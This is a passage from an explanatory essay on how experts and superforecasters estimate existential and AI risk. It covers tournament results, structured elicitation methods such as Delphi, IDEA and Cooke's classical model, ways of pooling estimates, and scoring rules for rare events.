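Solving for *x* gives 0.09%, so a negative finding would barely move them. It would move the concerned group more, because years of progress without such abilities would reassure them somewhat. Given both groups' expectations, one of the best questions would close 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants, or about 5%.

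That 5% depends on what the participants expected in 2023. An outcome that one side thought very unlikely could narrow the gap much further. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if a single question could settle most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about alignment research, and their cruxes included whether major powers would go to war, perhaps because a war could speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would pay more attention to new lethal technologies or to AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much about extinction from most advances in AI's abilities, or from its effects on the economy in the next few years.

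Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, but it could also be sensible, because if several careful colleagues abandon a position, they have probably seen a reason that others missed.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, and FRI scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

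| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The four outcomes are not independent, since a surge in the abilities of language models could have produced all four. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts by about 2.5 to 1, whereas multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would give about 65 to 1. Even the lower ratio is evidence about how fast AI improves, not directly about extinction risk, and the adversarial collaboration suggests that most progress of this kind would not change people's estimates of that risk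 much.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. In all these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. A general tendency to expect fast change would have made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better AI scores may owe less to special knowledge than they seem to.

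Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

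The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. titotal notes that, among the public, more accurate forecasters tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but this pattern did not appear among the experts. These results don't show whose long-term estimates to trust, and the next questions won't resolve until 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

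### A disagreement about timing

The participants agreed more about what AI would be able to do than about what would follow from it. In the tournament, the experts' median date for an advanced AI system with a long list of abilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters' answers are consistent with capable machines arriving but having only gradual effects because of regulation and slow adoption.

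A survey after the tournament asked for the risk of extinction on the assumption that AGI, or an economic boom of that size, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports the medians for the people who replied, who included 78 superforecasters and a little over 20 AI experts:

| Extinction risk from AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
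| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if the boom arrives by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| By 2200, if the boom arrives by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

Assuming that AGI arrives removes only part of the disagreement, so different expectations about AGI cannot fully explain it. Adding another century reduces the ratio much more, because the superforecasters' estimates triple while the experts' rise only slightly. But the gap in percentage points is still 2 in the last row, compared with 1.8 in the first. The follow-up questions also defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had.

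Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

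The two sides may therefore disagree more about when AI will be dangerous than about whether it will be. But the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being short of extinction. At a constant rate, a 30% risk over a thousand years would be about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics' estimate for an existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%, less than a twentieth of that. Either they expected most of the danger after 2100, or they expected most of the bad outcomes to be less than existential. The published medians do not show how much each expectation contributed to the gap.

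### Starting points

The sceptics in the collaboration tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of a species of eight billion people is improbable. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The two groups used different reference classes for the same event, and both classes are reasonable descriptions of the past. Neither group could show that its own was the right one, because AI resembles earlier technologies in some ways and a new species in others.

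The sceptics also put less trust than the concerned group in theoretical arguments with several steps. They doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One commenter suggested that this difference might be a result of the disagreement rather than its cause. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which usually takes a long argument, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about unrelated subjects and checking whether the concerned group still gave more weight to long arguments.

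Some evidence from the tournament suggests that people's general outlook affects their estimates. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Technical knowledge about AI should not by itself raise someone's estimate for nuclear war, but a belief that governments respond badly to danger, or that modern civilisation is fragile, would raise all three. People can argue about these beliefs with evidence from past crises, but they may never discuss them if they debate only AI.

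Personality may also explain some of the disagreement. The sceptics in the collaboration met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which may reflect greater conscientiousness, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. FRI had not measured either trait. Even if it had found a correlation, that would not show which group was right.

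### Misreadings and noise

Different readings of a question explain some of the gaps between published estimates. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but he was estimating existential catastrophe, not just extinction, over a period about twenty years longer. Everyone in the tournament had the same definitions, so different readings should matter less there. They might still matter somewhat, because the tournament counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Some participants argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people in remote places. That argument would not have lowered the estimate of someone who skimmed the definition and pictured the end of civilisation.

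Superforecasters and Ord rank the hazards differently, which misreading can't explain. Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, at 0.074% against 0.01%. Part of the difference may be due to the method. FRI's funders worried that a public discussion of pathogens could spread dangerous information, so FRI left the question about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament and asked it once, in the survey afterwards, with no debate.

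A comparison between two sets of superforecasters suggests that their forecasts contain a good deal of noise, meaning variation in people's answers that does not reflect any difference in what they believe. In a later survey that titotal cites, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. The second death toll is about 80 times as high, so it should be much less likely. Five extra years and different participants could explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it.

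Random noise could produce much of the spread within each group, but not the eightfold gap between the groups, because it would mostly cancel out in the median of 88 people. Nor would it make people who give higher estimates for AI also give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Stable personal habits in expressing small probabilities would produce both the spread and this correlation. If one person writes "1%" for anything improbable and another writes "0.001%", their answers will differ by a factor of 1,000 on every such question, even if they are equally worried. The public's answers changed by far more than a factor of 1,000 when FRI changed the format of the question.

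Asking the same people the same question again, after a period with no important news, would measure the noise directly. FRI has announced a panel that will repeatedly collect experts' predictions of AI progress. If individuals' answers about catastrophe changed by a factor of ten between rounds for no apparent reason, noise could explain a tenfold gap between two people without any difference in their evidence or worldview.

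## Do structured methods of expert elicitation give better numbers?

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for questioning experts and combining their answers. People who need a single number can use it when experts' answers differ by orders of magnitude. Engineers began using it on a large scale in the 1970s, and scientists have since applied it to food poisoning, air pollution and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

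### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. It works in rounds:

1. Each member of a panel answers the same questions separately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. People with extreme answers have to justify them.
3. The members revise their answers, and the facilitator may run further rounds.

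Anonymity makes it harder to defer to an eminent colleague, but members can still see where the majority stands. Beard and colleagues warn that some may move towards the majority view to avoid spoiling the agreement. Answers may therefore converge because of better reasoning or because of social pressure.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer variant that does not aim for consensus. Members first investigate the question and make a private estimate. For a quantity, they usually give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, so that the guess does not anchor the range. They then see one another's estimates and discuss the differences directly. Afterwards each person makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, usually with equal weights.

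The discussion can also improve the questions. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* describes an African ecology project in which experts met online for an hour to review the draft groups of species before rating them. The organisers often changed the groups as a result.

*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who helped develop IDEA, reports that the protocol has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. Scientists can check such predictions by repeating the experiments. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends that researchers testing treatments for rare diseases make a similar check by comparing the experts' estimates with the trial data once the data are available.

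### How test questions produce an expert's weight

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke took a different approach with his "classical model", in which experts answer test questions as well as the questions of interest. The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

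For each question an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst counts how many fall in each and calculates

*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the expected share for an interval and *s*ᵢ is the actual share. *D* is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. With *N* test questions, the accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of 2*ND* at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions and errors split evenly between high and low, the scores are:

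| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

A calibrated expert would expect one miss in ten, so luck can easily explain none or two, but hardly six.

An expert could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score, for information, rewards narrow ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and information scores. Suppose one expert has two misses and an information score of 1, and another has six misses and an information score of 2. Their products are 0.83 and about 0.004, so the second expert gets 0.4% of the total weight. In practice that expert would probably get none, because the model excludes anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off, which the analyst sets to give the combined panel the best score.

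*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts did badly on the test, with an accuracy score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the idea that an expert is well calibrated.

### Do the weights improve the answers?

Cooke and a colleague compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 early studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two reasons to discount this result. The comparison used the same formula to set the weights and to measure success, and it used the same test questions for both steps. A fairer comparison, called out-of-sample testing, sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the panel on the rest.

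Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies. They used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights, scored the panel on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every way of splitting the questions. Performance weights won 32 of the 33 comparisons in sample and 26 out of sample. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, an out-of-sample result at least this one-sided would have a probability of about 0.001. When Cooke and colleagues extended the set to 49 studies, performance weights won 42.

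The advantage was smaller out of sample. In the 33 studies, the performance-weighted panel's combined score was typically 3.4 times the equally weighted panel's in sample, compared with 1.6 times out of sample in the larger set. The gain also came from narrower ranges, as the average accuracy score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). An engineer may accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range, but someone estimating existential risk might not, because overconfidence is one of the main things elicitation is supposed to correct.

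Other researchers have found weaker results. Robert Clemen tested 14 early studies by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in only nine, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another team found no significant difference in 40 studies. Cooke objects that this kind of test is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the panel on that question. His objection is sound, but he invented the method and co-wrote both of the more favourable analyses.

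Ten or so test questions may also be too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two people's calibration. The questions may overlap, and if one misunderstanding causes three wrong answers, the standard formula treats them as three separate failures. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

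Luck doesn't explain all the differences in accuracy between experts. Cooke and colleagues took 49 studies and shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the members differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy score should have been higher than 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three studies, but this happened in 20.

The same data support asking for ranges even when the analyst wants only a best guess. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as those from combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. In the salmonella example, the average of the medians was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to the true value of 200.

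### Sea-level rise

The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the risk analyst Willy Aspinall used structured elicitation to estimate how much the ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2100, a process that climate models of the time represented poorly. Their median estimate, published in 2013, was 29 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres.

Bamber and Aspinall also asked some experts for the same estimate twice, two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. One could then give more weight to experts whose answers were stable. Beard and colleagues object that this test can't distinguish whether an answer changed because the expert was guessing or because the expert had learned something.

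The experts remained "exceedingly uncertain" about a key question, whether the recent loss of ice was a lasting trend or a natural fluctuation, and elicitation could measure that uncertainty but not remove it.

Ice-sheet studies also show how much experts' weights can depend on a few test questions. One such study in Colson and Cooke's data had ten experts and 11 test questions. Under one version of the weighting, the panel's scores were identical to its best member's, so that expert had evidently received all the weight. A later one, from 2018, had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated its weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had all the weight in some calculations and none in others. They conclude that such tests support the weighting method in general but can't validate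 the weights in a particular study.

### Why the weights may not carry over to extinction

Test questions for ice-sheet experts can at least concern the same ice and physics as the forecast. Extinction has no comparable test questions, which is why Beard and colleagues consider Cooke's method poorly suited to it. Analysts could test people on near-term AI milestones or disease outbreaks, but nobody has established how skill on those questions relates to skill at forecasting extinction.

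The questions in Cooke's test also differ in form from questions about extinction risk. The test measures whether a person's 5% and 95% limits are in the right place. It can't show whether someone can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk, because ten questions would almost never include an event that rare. A person could do very well on the test and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about extinction.

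Weighting people by accuracy could also make the result less stable. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so mild weights based on accuracy would have changed the average very little. But if Cooke's method had given nearly all the weight to one or two people, as it often does, the result would have been close to a random draw from estimates that ranged over many orders of magnitude.

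Some analysts instead ask experts to rate one another's reliability, then weight their estimates by those ratings. Beard and colleagues say that such weights often mean little, especially for existential risk. In a close-knit field, experts might earn high ratings simply by holding popular views.

### Which average?

Without defensible weights, the analyst has to weight the experts equally, but there are several ways to combine their answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows three ways of combining these answers, and how each result changes if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

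| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes 0.00001% | Highest answer becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.64% | 0.26% | 0.99% |

To get the last row, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

The mean is the right choice if one of the five experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one who does. It also keeps sums consistent. If each expert's probabilities for extinction from AI and from other causes add up to their total, the means will too, which is not generally true of the other two rules. But the mean depends heavily on the highest answers. The 50% answer contributes 10 of the mean's 12.2 percentage points, while the mean would barely change if the lowest answer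 were 100 times lower.

One careless or strategic answer at either end has little effect on the median, but the median also ignores how far the other answers are from it. If the experts with the two highest estimates both raised them to 99%, the median would still be 1%. The researcher Alexey Turchin has argued that the median is sometimes the wrong figure to use for existential risk. For AI safety, he would plan around the earliest date at which human-level AI might arrive instead of the median forecast.

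If one expert's estimate moves from 1% to 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds falls by about the same factor as it would rise if the estimate moved from 1% to 10%. This suits estimates that differ by factors. The geometric mean of odds is also what statisticians call "externally Bayesian", meaning that the analyst gets the same result by averaging before or after new evidence arrives. If all five experts see evidence that favours catastrophe by 10 to 1, each person's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean.

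With the mean, the result depends on whether the analyst averages the estimates before or after updating on the evidence. Updating the pooled 12.2% gives 58%, while updating each expert's estimate and then averaging gives 31%. A defender of the mean can reply that the evidence should also increase our trust in the experts who expected it. If the analyst adjusts the weights accordingly, both calculations give 58%.

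However, a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some tournament forecasters did answer zero. The analyst then has to replace each zero with a small number, and choosing one in a million rather than one in a trillion changes the result.

None of these averages is ideal when people have separate evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that favours an event by 4 to 1. Each will then estimate 80%, so any average of their estimates will also be 80%. But their combined evidence favours the event by 16 to 1, which gives 94%. This matters less if everyone has read the same papers, as many people who study existential risk have.

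It would be wrong to average the ends of ranges, too, which is a common shortcut.

If one expert thinks a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another thinks it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that this method failed the accuracy test in 18 of their 33 studies.

In the five-expert example, the arithmetic mean is 19 times the geometric mean of odds, although both use the same answers. A pooled estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless its author names the pooling rule and publishes the individual answers.

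### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging estimates helps more when people's errors are more independent. Suppose each person's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of 100 estimates will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.3.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because everyone relies on the same few arguments. If σ is the typical size of one person's error, measured in orders of magnitude, and ρ is the correlation, the typical error of an average of *N* estimates is

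σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.25, a group of ten people will typically be wrong by a factor of 3.7, and a group of 100 by a factor of 3.2. Even a million people would be wrong by a factor of about 3.2, because adding people doesn't reduce the error they share.

A shared bias can make a large group less accurate than one of its members. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be right about 16% of the time.

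This is a good reason to collect private estimates before any discussion, as IDEA does. Discussion can spread a misunderstanding as well as correct one, and the first estimates let the analyst see how much people changed their answers.

### Experts who thought the event was impossible

An elicitation can fail before the experts give any estimates to combine. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by David Manheim, who asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists had little experience with probabilities, and at first they disputed that such a disease could ever occur.

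Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged the experts to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not. He then asked what properties a disease would need to kill that many people. After this they gave useful answers and agreed reasonably well. One still thought such a pandemic was impossible, but now gave a reason: public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

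Other people can examine that reason by looking at how often public health measures failed in past epidemics, whereas a bare answer of zero gives them nothing to check. An emailed survey would probably have recorded the zeros without the reason.

However, Manheim's questions pushed the experts towards higher estimates. He challenged those who thought the event was impossible, and imagining a disaster in detail can make it seem more likely. The agreement he reached may partly reflect his own influence. A fairer test would randomly assign some experts to an interviewer who also asked them to imagine how an outbreak might be contained. The experts were also unwilling to be quoted, because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

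### The MIT study of AI risks

In 2020, Beard and colleagues knew of no Delphi study that had produced numerical estimates of existential risk. The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer, though it used a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. A group led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

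The experts rated the severity only of the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 respondents. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations to reduce the risks. Between rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous reasons for them.

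These were the five most severe risks by average rating:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

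With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, compared with 18 under business as usual, and none fell below 5%.

The meaning of these figures depends on the threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A $100 billion loss is roughly 0.1% of annual world economic output and need not involve any deaths. Other examples of catastrophic harm were a total surveillance state and a global breakdown of trust. An expert could therefore give false information a 13% chance of causing catastrophic harm without thinking it might kill anyone.

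The researchers had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but they raised it after pilot tests because some of the risks already cause more than that much damage a year. Over five years that damage would exceed $50 billion, so experts who added up losses over the whole period might have expected a modest increase to reach the threshold. The change also left a gap in the scale, because "severe" losses stopped at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion had no category.

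The researchers acknowledge that the examples of catastrophic harm may not be equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who both answered 20% could therefore have been thinking of very different events.

The reported figures are also means. If four out of five people say 2% and the fifth says 45%, the mean is 10.6%. Experts in the study disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, so "experts judged the risk to be above 10%" may not describe what most of them thought.

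The 18 risks also can't simply be combined as if they were independent. If each had a 10% chance, that would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. The researchers warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not estimate a joint probability.

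Estimating existential risk from these results would require knowing how often harm at this level would lead to extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the study did not include that question. The experts' answers are compatible with one in ten of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities being existential, which would make the risk by 2030 about 2%, and also with one in 1,000, which would make it about 0.02%.

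The panel is better evidence of what AI risk specialists worry about and how much they think pragmatic mitigations would help. They expected these mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. The exact ranking of risks is less reliable, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and different experts often rated different risks.

The three rounds may have cleared up misunderstandings, but they could not correct for who was on the panel. Some people had nominated themselves, and 20% of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. The researchers accept that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters.

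## Can skill at estimating rare catastrophes be tested?

Experienced forecasters have a record of predictions about elections, wars and prices that other people have scored, and the best forecasters have stayed accurate for years. A similar record for rare catastrophes would show whose estimates to trust. But testing such forecasts is at least as hard as eliciting them, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

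### How scoring rules work

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is zero or negative, and scores nearer zero are better.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
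|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999998 | 0.000000000001 | −13.8 | −0.000001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a Brier score of 0.16 for answering 80%, 0.17 for answering 90% and 0.20 for answering 100%.

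When a rare event doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get almost the same score. If it does happen, their logarithmic scores differ widely, but their Brier scores barely differ. A forecast of zero then gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. Zeros also cause problems in other calculations that use logarithms. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which analysed forecasts from the US intelligence community's tournaments, replaced every forecast of 0 with 0.001 and every forecast of 1 with 0.999.

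### Forecasters F and G

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer questions about a different set of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million.

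F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "empirically undetectable".

In their argument, ε is G's minimum, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events F's average advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule, so over all events it is roughly ε² and ε³ respectively. But each forecaster's score varies widely from one question to the next, with a variance of about 0.1. Detecting the advantage despite this variation takes around 1/ε⁴ questions under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule.

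These rough figures leave out constant factors. A new calculation, which is not from their essay or any other published source, includes them and gives even larger numbers, about 2 billion and 2 trillion questions for each forecaster. But nearly all of that difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions, because F may draw a harder set by chance. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on every question whose true probability is above 1%, so luck on those questions cancels out.

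Suppose, then, that both answer the same questions and that the true probabilities lie evenly between 0 and ε. Under the logarithmic rule, F's average advantage per question is about ε/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average advantage is 1.645 standard errors above zero, which requires

*N* ≈ 1.645² × (ε/4) / (ε/4)² ≈ 11/ε

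Under the Brier rule the average advantage is about ε²/3 and the variance about ε³/3, so *N* is about 8/ε. If the questions cover all probabilities from 0 to 1, only a fraction ε of them are useful, and both numbers must be divided by ε again.

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, all probabilities (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for F and G, all probabilities, constants restored | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
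| Same for both, all probabilities | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Same for both, true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |
| Same for both, true probabilities and G's minimum at or below 1 in a million | 11 million | 8 million |

The fourth row is easy to check without a scoring rule. G would give 1% to each of 1,000 events, so ten of them should happen, but only about five would.

With enough questions about unlikely events, researchers can therefore detect a habit of never giving a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds up much better for claims of one in a million, because testing those would still take about ten million questions.

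The calculation understates how many questions a tester would need. It assumes that F is exactly right, whereas a real forecaster would make errors too. It also treats the questions as independent. If they came in groups of ten that always turned out the same way, a tester would need ten times as many. Finally, it requires only a 95% chance that F is ahead. An 80% chance that F's lead is statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level would require about 2.3 times as many questions. The normal approximation behind the formula is also rough when only about five events happen.

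Even the smaller numbers are large by the standards of forecasting research. The intelligence community's tournaments posed about 100 to 150 questions a year. At 150 a year, posing 110,000 questions would take more than 700 years, and posing 1,100 would take about seven years if all of them concerned events with a probability below 1%.

Very large overestimates are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of about 300 events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. That is enough to reject the 1%, because if it were correct, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events. But the error could still go unnoticed in an overall score. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on everyday events and wildly overestimates rare ones. Each false 1% worsens this forecaster's score by about 0.01 under the logarithmic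 rule, so an average advantage of 0.01 on an equal number of everyday questions would cancel the loss. Publishing separate scores for low-probability questions would solve this particular problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates, because the penalty for underestimating a rare event can be so large. They say that forecasters who have only a range in mind should rationally answer towards the top of it. They explain in a footnote that the best answer under the rule is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should answer 0.505%. That is much nearer the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it is also the correct probability for that person to bet on, so the rule does not introduce a bias.

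### Does the skill transfer?

It is possible to find ten million questions about very unlikely events, for example by asking of every airline flight in a year whether it will crash. Forecasters would do well on these questions by looking up the accident rate. There is no such rate for extinction, so passing the test would be little evidence of someone's ability to estimate its chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point by imagining a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the announcement, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting alien landings. The same difficulty applies to Cooke's test questions and the short-range questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

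AI progress offers a partial test of whether forecasting skill carries over between fields. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters' advantage in geopolitics seems not to have carried over to AI. However, as with the tournament's AI questions, the misses may all reflect one large surprise.

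### Rewarding people for predicting one another

In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, the method the tournament used to reward long-range forecasts. Two groups answer the same question, and forecasters earn more the closer they come to the other group's answer. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth can best match its answer by doing the same.

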